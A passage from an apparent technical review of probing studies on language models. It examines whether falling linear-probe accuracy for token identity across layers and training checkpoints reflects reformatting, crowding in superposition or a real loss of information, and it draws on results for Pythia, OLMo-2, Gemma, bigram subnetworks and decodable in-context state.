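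The other exception is one of the two embedding models, a modified Gemma 3 with full attention, in which every position can attend to every other. In this model, a neighbouring position could copy the token in an early layer and pass it back later, so recovery doesn't show what the middle state contained.

Li and Subramani's results for finished models show a similar dip with a different probe. In Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe gets 82% of English lexemes right a quarter of the way through the layers, 69% halfway and 79% at three-quarters. The figures for OLMo-2-7B are 88%, 76% and 81%. Some of this recovery may come from split words, because their earlier pieces are at other positions and can still contribute to the lexeme. Pythia-6.9B and the GPT-2 models show no recovery at these depths, so we can't use the inference to determine whether their middle layers lost anything.

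In Gemma 3, a linear probe that had to choose among 1,000 word senses also got worse at the same intermediate depths and then partly recovered. Scores on several tests of sentence meaning, including text classification and retrieval, dipped there too. These results would better fit a change of format that affects many kinds of information. If the middle layers were instead discarding surface detail to make room for meaning, meaning should get easier to read there. The recovery doesn't rule out crowding, though, because later layers could also remove whatever was interfering with the probe.

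These findings concern depth, but they have one implication for training. In an untrained network, the middle layers probably leave the token easy to read, because the embedding passes along the residual stream and random layers do little to hide it. If the finished network has a low point there, readability must have fallen during training, and the recovery in later layers suggests that much of this fall was reversible. But the fall may have happened entirely in the first few hundred steps, in which case it would not explain a decline that continues for hundreds of thousands of steps.

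The probe itself may exaggerate the dip. Its linear map starts as the identity, and the probe may have too little training data to find the best map in layers where that map is far from the identity. In a model with 3,840-entry hidden states, the map has almost 15 million weights, and the researchers typically trained it on 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, or 150,000 tokens in all. A penalty also favors maps close to the identity, but it is tiny. Even a random rotation would add only about 0.008 to the loss, which would be around 12 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

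### Invertible, but not easy to decode

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard decoder-only transformers, different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, so in principle that state identifies the whole text. Roughly, the proof is that two texts produce exactly the same vector only if the weights satisfy a particular equation, and randomly chosen weights have zero probability of doing so. Because the vocabulary and context length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of texts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A finite number of gradient-descent steps doesn't change this. The paper's experiments compared billions of pairs of hidden states from six language models and found no collisions.

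If the theorem applies at every checkpoint, the mutual information between the text and the last hidden state is always at its maximum, whether the network is random, predicts like a bigram model or is fully trained. It therefore can't explain why a probe's accuracy changes. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, had the same problem with image networks. They point out that a deterministic network with real-valued outputs preserves a discrete input exactly, so we learn nothing about the network from its exact information content. To get a meaningful measure, they added random noise to the outputs in their test cases.

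Exact invertibility guarantees little in practice. Suppose a network stores a number between 0 and 1 that describes the topic, rounded to three decimal places, and adds the token's vocabulary number multiplied by 10⁻¹². Anyone using exact arithmetic can recover the token from the later decimal places. But tiny amounts of noise would make the token unrecoverable, and so would rounding in the number formats that models commonly use, some of which keep only two or three significant digits.

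The injectivity paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the whole text from hidden states. Working from left to right, it runs the model on candidates for each token until the result matches the hidden state. This requires the model's weights, the correct preceding tokens and possibly tens of thousands of attempts per position. A probe, by contrast, is given only one vector and has to apply the same fixed rule in every context.

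The mid-depth recovery therefore adds to the theorem, which would hold even if the token survived only in the twelfth decimal place. A few ordinary transformer layers can make the token easier for a linear probe to read again, so the middle state must have held it in a reasonably robust form.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* gives an earlier example. Feucht and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama models, linear probes at the last token of multi-token words and names quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. Llama 2 splits "northeastern", for example, into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means much. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model turns such pieces into a representation of the whole word.

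On that reading, "erasure" can be a form of reformatting. Someone who knows that the word is "northeastern" and has the tokenizer can work out that its last token is "astern". But a linear probe would have to learn to map the vectors for several unrelated words to the same token. As a network learns to assemble words from their tokens, probes for tokens could lose accuracy while probes for whole words gain it, even if the network isn't short of capacity.

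### A neural-network probe that is not always stronger

Li and Subramani compared a linear probe with a small neural network, which is the most direct test so far of whether models store word identity non-linearly. The neural network was slightly more accurate on lexemes on average, and they describe lexical identity as becoming "increasingly non-linear deeper in the network". The table shows the neural network's advantage on English lexemes for seven finished models, in percentage points.

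| Model | First layer | 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | −1.0 | +10.6 | +14.6 | +8.7 | −45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −5.3 | +16.0 | +29.1 | +23.2 | +13.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.5 | +5.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 | −22.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.4 | −3.7 | −4.2 | −14.6 | −11.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.7 | −0.6 | +7.8 | +3.7 | −14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −1.7 | +6.2 | +1.0 | −27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | +1.4 | +6.1 | +2.4 | −18.1 |

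Halfway through the layers, the neural network does better than the linear probe in every model except Pythia. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain information about lexemes that the linear probe misses. The gains occur at about the depth where the token-identity probes did worst. In the last layer, however, the neural network does worse than the linear probe in six of the seven models.

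Li and Subramani's accuracy figures suggest that word identity becomes partly non-linear, but their selectivity scores seem to contradict this, even in the middle layers. In OLMo-2-7B's middle layer, selectivity is 15 points for the linear probe and 12 for the neural network. They found lower selectivity for the neural network across most models and layers, and concluded that some of its extra accuracy reflects memorisation. They write that, by this criterion, a regularised linear probe can already get most of the recoverable signal.

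For word identity, accuracy is a better guide than selectivity, because the control task also tests word identity. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, control accuracy is 49% for the linear probe and 80% for the neural network, most likely because the neural network recognises many more word forms. We would expect low selectivity from a probe that found non-linearly stored words, though in a grammatical task it would be a good reason for suspicion.

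The neural network's small hidden layer is a more serious problem. Its 64 units have to separate thousands of lexemes. If each lexeme had a random direction in 64 dimensions, the closest wrong lexeme would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the right one. In the 4,096 dimensions available to the linear probe, the figure would be about 0.06. A trained probe can arrange its directions better than at random, but 64 dimensions still leave much less room to separate the lexemes than 4,096.

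The neural network is also much smaller than the linear probe, with about 760,000 weights compared with 32 million for a model with 4,096-entry hidden states and all 7,848 lexemes. It can draw curved boundaries that the linear probe can't, but it can't reproduce every linear probe. If it does better, the hidden state must contain information that the linear probe missed. A worse result, like those on Pythia at every depth in the table, doesn't show that the information is linear or that a better non-linear probe would find nothing more.

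### Building a fairer decoder

Spiridonov and colleagues used a decoder that avoids this problem. They tested how well it could reconstruct the small patch of inputs to a convolutional layer from the layer's outputs. They started with the best linear decoder, which has an exact solution, and added a neural network alongside it. The network's output weights start at zero, so the combined decoder initially makes the same predictions as the linear one. Training can then improve on those predictions, and early stopping limits overfitting. They tried networks with 1, 4 and 16 times as many hidden units as the layer has outputs.

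They also refitted the decoders after shuffling the targets, so that each output was paired with the wrong patch. Any score on this task reflects what the decoder can achieve without a real relation between the two. A similar check for word identity would shuffle the labels across individual occurrences, so that "walk" had one label in one sentence and another in the next, and recognising the word wouldn't help. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, this check wouldn't penalise a probe for identifying words, which is its purpose.

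Spiridonov and colleagues scored each decoder by the share of variance it reconstructs on unseen patches. Both quality tests they had set in advance failed. They required the score to change by less than 0.01 between 4 and 16 times the width in at least 80% of cases, but it did so in 63%. They also required the shuffled score to stay below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but it did so in 58%. In layers whose inputs have more important directions than the layer has outputs, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the score of any one decoder is only a lower bound there, as they acknowledge.

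Changing the decoder affected the differences between networks less than the scores themselves. In 18 of 20 cases, the difference between a trained layer and a random one kept its sign when the researchers replaced the linear decoder with the widest. The median change in the difference was 0.01, and the largest was about 0.06. If training had mainly hidden information from linear decoders, we would expect wider decoders to improve the trained layers' scores considerably more than the random layers'. These results are only weak evidence against reformatting in those networks, because most of the differences were small to begin with. Reconstructing a patch of an image network's values is also a very different task from identifying a word in a residual stream.

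### The test across checkpoints

If reformatting makes word identity less linear, a stronger refitted probe should lose less accuracy than a refitted linear probe between early and late checkpoints. Suppose the linear probe falls from 95% to 80%. If a modest non-linear probe falls from 96% to 95% over the same steps, nearly all of the linear probe's decline is reformatting. If it falls from 96% to 82%, nearly all of the decline remains unexplained, and crowding or a real loss of information becomes more likely.

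The size of the stronger probe matters as much as its accuracy. Since a hidden state almost surely determines the text, a sufficiently elaborate decoder with enough data could in principle close the gap at any checkpoint. Reformatting is an interesting explanation only if a fairly small decoder can do so. It would make sense to fit decoders of increasing width at each checkpoint, starting from the linear solution, and compare the size required at each checkpoint to reach a given accuracy. The number of examples per word should also vary, since a probe's sensitivity to context depends on it.

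No published study seems to have run this test for token identity. Li and Subramani came closest, using both linear and neural-network probes and examining checkpoints, but they don't report whether the gap between the probes widened during training. They say that lexemes in OLMo-2 become "harder to probe linearly", but their evidence is the fall in accuracy, which a real loss of information would also produce. Their probes couldn't answer the question for Pythia, because the neural network does worse than the linear probe even on the finished model. OLMo-2-7B is more promising, because in the finished model's middle layer the neural network recovers 8 percentage points that the linear probe misses. If the neural network had almost no advantage at step 5,000, non-linear encoding could explain a decline of about that size. If it was already 8 points ahead, the later decline would need another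 explanation.

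## Crowding: more features in the same dimensions

The hidden state for "walk" differs from one occurrence to the next because it also contains information about the sentence so far. That information doesn't help a probe tell "walk" from "talk", so it acts as noise for this probe, though it isn't random. If training adds more of it, the probe can lose accuracy even while the network encodes the word as strongly as before. This is crowding, and it differs from a capacity shift, in which the signal for the word itself gets weaker.

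### Signal and noise

Let D be the difference between the average hidden state for "walk" and the average for "talk". Let S be the covariance matrix that describes how the hidden states for each word spread around their average. If the two words are equally common, and their spreads are Gaussian with the same S, the separation between them is

d′ = √(Dᵀ S⁻¹ D)

and the best accuracy that a linear probe can reach is

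Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In one dimension, d′ is just the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The table shows what happens in two dimensions, one along the gap and one at right angles to it.

| Case | Gap between averages | Noise along the gap | Noise at right angles | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% |
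| Crowding | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84.1% |
| Weaker signal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 84.1% |
| New features at right angles | 4 | 1 | 10 | 97.7% |

Crowding and a weaker signal lower accuracy by the same amount, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. The last row shows that extra features cause crowding only if they vary along directions the probe needs.

Even overlapping noise may reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose one new feature varies along a direction at 60° to the gap. The probe can read along a direction perpendicular to the new feature, which still captures 87% of the gap (the sine of 60°). d′ then stays above 3.46 and accuracy above 95.8%, however strong the new feature is.

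To do more damage, the new features must cover all the directions that separate the two words, which takes many features in a wide hidden state. Suppose each feature has a random direction, is active 1% of the time and moves the hidden state by 4 units when active. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 16, or about 0.16, and on average only 1/4,096 of this falls along any given direction in a 4,096-entry state. Raising the noise's standard deviation along the gap from 1 to 2 adds 3 units of variance, which would take about 78,000 such features, or about 15,000 in a 768-entry state.

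### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can nevertheless represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which the paper calls superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the toy model as

h = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

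The network compresses a list of feature values f into a shorter vector h, then reconstructs the list approximately from h. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW show how much each feature leaks into the readings of the others.

With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is inactive. When features are often active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the rest. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

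Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. It subtracts 0.81 from the other two, but the ReLU removes negative values. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also identifies positive overlap as the harmful kind. Interference is also infrequent at 90% sparsity, since the other four features are all inactive about 66% of the time.

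*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the expected interference depends on how often features are active as well as how much they overlap. It also says that important features and those the network must read precisely tend to get cleaner directions.

Token identity is an unusual case because each position has exactly one current token. The features for "walk" and "talk" as current tokens are never active together, so they can't interfere the way two features of the toy model do. Any crowding must come from other information at the same position, such as the topic, the grammar of the sentence or copies of earlier tokens.

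Training should keep other features out of the directions that encode the token as long as later layers use them, because interference would raise the loss. Once later layers no longer use the token information, this pressure disappears. Crowding is therefore most likely in the late layers, where a capacity shift would also be most likely to remove that information.

Token identity is more vulnerable to crowding than a two-way feature because it has many more possible values. In the earlier model, a probe scores every label, and the right label's average score is 5 standard deviations above the others. If the noise doubles, that lead shrinks to 2.5 standard deviations. Accuracy then falls from 99.98% to 96% with two labels, but from 88% to about 10% with 7,848 labels, the number of lexemes in the English data. Crowding could therefore badly reduce accuracy for lexemes but have much less effect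 on accuracy for inflection, which has only eight labels.

### How many dimensions the hidden states use

If features are crowded, one might expect the hidden states to occupy few dimensions. The table extends the earlier comparison of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B to more of the finished models that Li and Subramani studied. It again gives the number of principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance.

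| Model | Width | Components, first layer | Components, middle layer | Components, last layer | Lexeme accuracy, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | 61.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | 86.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 | 69.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 | 75.5% |
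| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 79.6% |

In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count drops to one in the middle of the network and then mostly recovers, except in GPT-2 Small. Li and Subramani describe a gradual decline in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. This is only partly right for Llama and OLMo-2, whose counts at the 90% threshold rise before they fall. At the 50% threshold, though, OLMo-2's count falls from 404 to 310 to 41.

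The collapse coincides with a few coordinates that take very large values. The largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layers are around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama and OLMo-2. If one coordinate of a 4,096-entry state has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, the large coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the variance, so one component passes the 90% threshold. A probe can still use the other 4,095 coordinates, which vary exactly as they did before.

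The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to decodability, which depends on the size of the gap between two words compared with the noise in the same direction. If the words differ by 0.4 along a direction where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, d′ is 4 and a linear probe can reach 97.7% accuracy, as in the first row of the earlier table. The variance along this direction is only 0.05, about one twenty-millionth of the variance of the large coordinate.

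An experiment by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, suggests that models rely on these low-variance directions. They removed the 10 or 50 highest-variance directions from the hidden states and tested the models on four-option multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy hardly changed, going from 89.6% to 89.3% without the top 10 directions and 90.6% without the top 50. It fell to 20.2%, no better than guessing, when they kept only the top 10, and to 32.7% when they kept only the top 50. OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. The experiment tested question answering, but researchers could easily repeat it with a lexeme probe.

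### Collapse, expansion and compression during training

To follow dimensionality through training, Li and colleagues used a measure called RankMe, or effective rank. If p_i is the share of the variance along principal component i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

When the variance is spread evenly over k directions, RankMe equals k. In the example with one large coordinate, it is about 1.06.

Across checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank of the last layer's hidden states went through three phases. It collapsed while the learning rate was warming up, grew two- to threefold, and then declined as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. These measurements used the final token of each of 15,000 web-text sequences. Intermediate layers went through the same phases.

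Li and colleagues also compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model, which predicts from the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training corpus. In the trivia questions they used, 89% of these stretches were at most five tokens long. The correlation between the two models' predictions rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

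This suggests that crowding could explain the drop in lexeme accuracy. During the expansion, the network spreads its features over more dimensions and learns short n-grams. During the compression, it pushes features closer together, so lexeme accuracy falls just as the fit to n-grams stops improving. The two changes would coincide even if the network kept encoding the lexeme.

The first collapse in effective rank is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) measured effective rank in three Pythia models on seven kinds of text, including arithmetic problems and grammar tests. It fell by 50% to 90% from step 0 to a low between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. The low came at roughly the time when Pythia did best on text sampled from unigram and bigram models. If having fewer dimensions made features harder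 to decode, lexeme accuracy should have dipped at about step 100 and recovered while the fit to low-order statistics was getting worse. Li and Subramani mention no such dip when they describe their Pythia curves, which begin at step 1.

Billa's small models also show that a network can use token identity while its effective rank is low. He trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on arithmetic, sorting and other simple tasks. Effective rank dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps. Between steps 400 and 700, all six models learned to copy five-digit strings, which requires distinguishing the digits. But distinguishing ten digits is far easier than distinguishing thousands of words.

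The later compression fits the decline in probe accuracy better, at least in direction. On text from Pythia's training corpus, the effective rank of the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000. If the same total interference were spread evenly over 7% fewer dimensions, the noise in each direction would rise by about 4%. In the model with 7,848 labels, that would lower accuracy from 88% to about 84%. A small compression could therefore visibly lower lexeme accuracy, if effective rank measured the room available to features.

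Both the geometric phases and the lexeme accuracies are available mainly as plotted curves, so their timing is too imprecise to test this. OLMo-2-7B might provide a better test, because Li and colleagues note that its training may include further rounds of expansion and compression. If effective rank controlled decodability, lexeme accuracy should recover during a second expansion, but Li and Subramani describe a general decline up to step 734,000.

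Even a precise match in timing wouldn't establish crowding, because effective rank can rise when crowding gets worse. In the two-dimensional example with a gap of 4, the gap contributes 4 units of variance along its direction.

| | Noise variance along the gap | Total variance along the gap | Variance at right angles | Effective rank | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 5 | 45 | 1.4 | 97.7% |
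| After | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 84.1% |

The variance is more evenly spread afterwards, so effective rank rises, but more of the noise now lies along the direction the probe needs. An expansion could therefore cause crowding by adding variance to directions that used to have little, and a compression could relieve it. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to measure the noise along the directions that separate words, which effective rank doesn't do.

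The depth of the collapse adds little evidence for or against crowding. In Billa's small models, the collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output and weakest in the early layers for all 32 combinations of task and model size he compared. Li and Subramani found that lexeme representations kept changing most in later layers. Crowding could explain both patterns, but so could a final layer that keeps only what the next prediction requires.

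### Why early features may dominate the variance

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model trained to classify inputs, with some classes more common than others. The model first separated the common classes. Directions that already carried a lot of variance then grew fastest, because each grew in proportion to its current size. When the model later separated the rare classes, it had too few dimensions to give them new directions, so it reused the dominant ones.

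The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when the model had enough room, with three dimensions for four classes. This supports the idea that a shortage of dimensions makes features share directions. But the toy model's classes correspond to next tokens, so it only shows how information about different predictions might come to overlap, not that this information would also overlap with the identity of the current token.

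*Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a related bias in networks trained to compute several features of their inputs. Features that were simpler or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variance in the networks' representations, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well.

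If this holds for language models, a feature's share of the variance partly reflects when the network learned it. Surface features would tend to have large gaps, which should protect them from interference by later features with less variance. Crowding would then require a great many later features, or a few that overlapped heavily with the token directions. The bias is also a reason not to treat variance as a measure of what a network encodes. A surface feature's share could fall just because other features had grown, and a probe would lose no accuracy if those features were orthogonal to the surface feature.

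### Same data, different widths

Crowding should be less severe in a wider hidden state. This can be tested by training models of different widths with the same number of layers, on the same data in the same order. Suppose later training adds the same total interference to a model with 1,024 dimensions and one with 4,096, and this raises the noise in the narrower model from 1 to 2. Each direction in the wider model gets a quarter as much added variance, so its noise rises only from 1 to 1.32. For two words with a gap of 4, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1% in the narrower model and to 93.5% in the wider one.

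The Pythia models all trained on the same data in the same order, and two pairs differ in width but not in depth. The 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Li and Subramani probed only the largest of these four models, so their results don't include a comparison within either pair. Two of Billa's small models also have the same depth, 12 layers, with widths of 768 and 1,024, but Billa didn't train probes on the wider one. His probes on the other models predicted the correct answer to a task instead of the current token, and the models' vocabulary of only 41 tokens fits easily in 768 dimensions.

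A wide model may use its extra dimensions to learn more features. In the toy models of superposition, the researcher sets the number of features, so extra width reduces interference. Language has a practically unlimited number of rare features worth learning, so a wide model could end up as crowded as a narrow one. Finding that probe accuracy declines equally in both would therefore be weak evidence against crowding.

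The formula Φ(d′/2) gives the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, but a probe trained on a few examples can be much less accurate. Suppose two words have d′ = 4 in 4,096 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe that estimates each word's average from five examples is only about 57% accurate, because small errors in all 4,096 dimensions add up. With 1,000 examples per word, it is about 95% accurate.

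Appending 3,072 columns of random noise to the narrow model's hidden states would give both probes the same number of weights and make overfitting about as easy for one as for the other. The noise occupies its own dimensions, so it doesn't lower the best possible accuracy. This is better than projecting the wide model's hidden states down to 1,024 dimensions, which would also equalize the number of weights but would force features to overlap and hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

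A smaller decline in the wide model would support either crowding or a capacity shift, since a wide network is also less likely to drop a feature. One way to separate them is to replace a single word in a sentence, such as "walk" with "talk", and subtract one hidden state at that position from the other. The preceding text is the same in both versions, so anything the states encode about that text alone cancels out. The difference shows how strongly, and in which direction, the network encodes the word in that context.

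The raw length of this difference can't distinguish weaker signals from more noise, because transformers rescale the hidden state before each layer uses it, so halving every signal has the same effect as doubling all the noise. The length could instead be compared with that of the difference for a feature the network learned early and kept, such as inflection, measured by replacing "walks" with "walked". If the difference between words shrinks over training relative to the difference between inflections, the network is encoding words more weakly, as a capacity shift predicts. If their ratio stays the same but the noise grows relative to both, the cause is crowding. If the direction of the difference between "walk" and "talk" varies increasingly across contexts, the network is reformatting the word instead.

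## When outputs and internal representations change separately

A network's output can be a poor guide to what the network contains. A mechanism for low-order statistics can keep working while other parts of the network change the final prediction, and a hidden state can contain a feature that hardly affects the prediction. So a network whose predictions no longer look like bigram statistics may still contain everything it used to make predictions that did, contrary to the capacity argument.

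### A bigram term inside a prediction far from bigrams

Suppose a network is predicting the word after "New" in an article about jazz, and only "York" and "Orleans" are possible. A bigram model favours "York" by 10 to 1, and the network's first layer computes these odds. Later layers add scores based on the preceding text, which favour "Orleans" by 100 to 1. Adding scores before the softmax multiplies the odds, so the network ends up favouring "Orleans" by 10 to 1.

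The divergence of this prediction from the bigram model is

(10/11 − 1/11) · log₂ 10 ≈ 2.7 bits

Before the later layers learned anything about jazz, it was zero. The bigram mechanism hasn't changed in the meantime, and it still matters, because without it the odds for "Orleans" would be 100 to 1. We can write any prediction that uses the whole context c this way, with x as the current token:

log p(w | c) = log p(w | x) + log [p(w | c) / p(w | x)]

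A network could compute the first term early in training and keep it while improving the second for the rest of training. Its fit to bigrams would then get steadily worse. The formula doesn't show that real networks train this way.

### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for such a mechanism in the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. They froze the weights and trained a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, to minimize

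cross-entropy(bigram model, masked network) + λ · (average mask value)

The first term rewards the masked network for predicting like a bigram model, and the second rewards switching weights off. During the search, the mask values move towards 0 or 1, and the weights that remain on form the bigram subnetwork. The search excludes the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalization parameters.

In every model, the search found a subnetwork whose log-probabilities for the words that actually came next correlated with the bigram model's at above 0.95. The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

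Chang and Bergen trained another subnetwork, similar in size to the bigram subnetwork, to imitate the full model as closely as possible. Removing either one from the full model raised its loss by about the same amount. Without the bigram subnetwork, the model only repeated one frequent token. Removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

In Pythia-1B, the subnetwork reached its best correlation at around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions came closest to bigrams. Between those points, the full model's fit to bigrams worsened while the subnetwork got better at producing bigram predictions. Someone who looked only at the outputs would have concluded that the model was already losing its bigram statistics.

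After that, the subnetwork became less compact. With 500,000 weights, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, which lowered the share of variance explained from 90% to 84%. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reused these weights for more nuanced predictions. The change is small and resembles a capacity shift, but in the weights rather than the hidden states.

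Michaelov and colleagues describe the later bigram circuits as "less effective and less distinct". The circuits are less effective only when the number of weights is fixed, since without a size limit the fully trained Pythia-1B still contains a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.987. "Less distinct" presumably refers to the subnetwork's spread across layers. By the last checkpoint, 17.9% of its weights were in attention layers, though the first feed-forward layer still had the largest share.

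The search itself may find too much, however. A mask for Pythia-1B involves 805 million on-or-off choices, so it could assemble a bigram predictor that the full model never uses as one. Chang and Bergen checked this by running the search, with no size limit, on networks with random weights:

| Network searched (Pythia-1B) | Correlation with bigram model |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.987 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings and unembedding | 0.986 |
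| Everything random | 0.896 |

Random layers do as well as trained ones if the embeddings are trained, so much of the bigram information must be in the embeddings. With all the layers' weights set to zero, the embeddings and unembedding gave only 0.628, but a fitted linear map between them gave 0.936. Chang and Bergen therefore don't claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction internally and later revises it. The removal experiment is better evidence that the trained model uses these weights, but most of them are in early layers, so removing them would probably also disrupt later computations that depend on those layers. Running the sparse search on random layers with trained embeddings, at each checkpoint, would show how much of the compact subnetwork comes from training the layers.

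The subnetwork's location also affects what probe accuracy can show. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer rotates the hidden states away from the current token's embedding by a median of 56 degrees and brings them closer to the final next-token states. A bigram mechanism that works mostly at this depth needs the current token only there. Later layers could then make the token harder to read without disabling the mechanism, so a fall in probe accuracy in those layers would not show whether the model had kept its bigram statistics.

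### Readable answers that the model gets wrong

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied the opposite case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. They tested whether models can use associations that appear only in the prompt. Each prompt paired several entities with single-token words, added distracting tokens, and ended with a query for the word paired with one of the entities. They tried to read that word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt with a linear probe. With six pairs, picking one of the listed words at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

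At a fixed middle layer, probe accuracy rose during training in the 1-, 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models and ended between about 65% and 71%. It showed no clear trend in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models, where it ended at or barely above the guessing rate. The trends in the two largest models are based on only seven checkpoints each.

For Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha also sorted the model's errors by whether the probe had the right answer and whether the model gave that answer at least one-sixth of the probability among the six listed words. Each column of the table is based on 400 trials.

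| Type of error | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right, score high | 11 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| Probe right, score low | 64 | 64 | 134 | 147 |
| Probe wrong, score high | 34 | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| Probe wrong, score low | 221 | 210 | 126 | 40 |
| All errors | 330 | 321 | 306 | 272 |

Errors where the probe was right but the model gave the answer a low score grew from 64 to 147 because the probe improved so much, from being right on 23% of all errors to 83%. Errors with a low score fell from 285 to 187, and the share of errors with a high score rose from 14% to 31%. The output was therefore improving too, only more slowly than the probe, so the growth from 64 to 147 doesn't show that answers encoded in the model's internal representations increasingly fail to reach its output.

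Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which could account for some of the probe's improvement. The saved data also don't identify individual trials, so we can't tell whether any particular error moved from one group to another.

### A wrong answer with all the information in the scores

Even a perfect probe on wrong answers wouldn't show that the information failed to reach the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove this with an example in which the correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final hidden state R equals Z, and the model's scores for the two labels are

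S = (0, Z − 2)

The score for label 1 is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. It is always lower than the score for label 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe of the hidden state gives the right answer on every error, but the right answer can also be read from the score for label 1, which determines Z exactly.

After the softmax, label 1 has a probability of 12% when it is wrong and 27% when it is right. With two candidates, an even share would be 50%, so all these errors would count as "probe right, score low" in the table above. An increase in these errors therefore doesn't show that information is being lost on the way to the output.

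To find out whether it is, we have to compare the hidden state with the full set of scores. Because the model computes S from R, the information about Z that the hidden state has and the scores lack is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

In the example, both terms on the right are zero. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to estimate this quantity in Pythia-1.4B by fitting one linear decoder to the final hidden state and another to the scores of 25 candidate words. They tested both decoders on prompts with new wording.

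On the model's errors at step 143,000, the decoder of the scores had a loss only 0.007 lower than the decoder of the hidden state, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher. This test found no sign that the final state contained anything the scores lacked. At step 1,000, the decoder of the scores had a loss 1.8 lower. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal decoder could not do better with the scores than with the state, so this gap has to come from the fitting. The state has far more entries than the 25 scores, and there were only 20 training examples per word.

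The late result is also weak evidence. The decoders identified the right word on 14% and 18% of the 193 errors, about as often as a random choice among the six listed words. Two decoders that perform near chance can easily have the same loss, whatever the hidden state contains. The comparison also used only one model, one random seed and one new prompt template, as Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge, and it covered only the final hidden state. A separate implementation, using a fixed layer chosen on separate data, recovered the right word on 95% of the finished model's errors, so some information could become harder to read between that layer and the last one.

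In a related test, six models had to track a variable's value through short Python programs. When the models gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one far more often than chance, but it never did better than the models' own scores. The value it recovered was often the model's second choice, as we would expect from the example with two scores.

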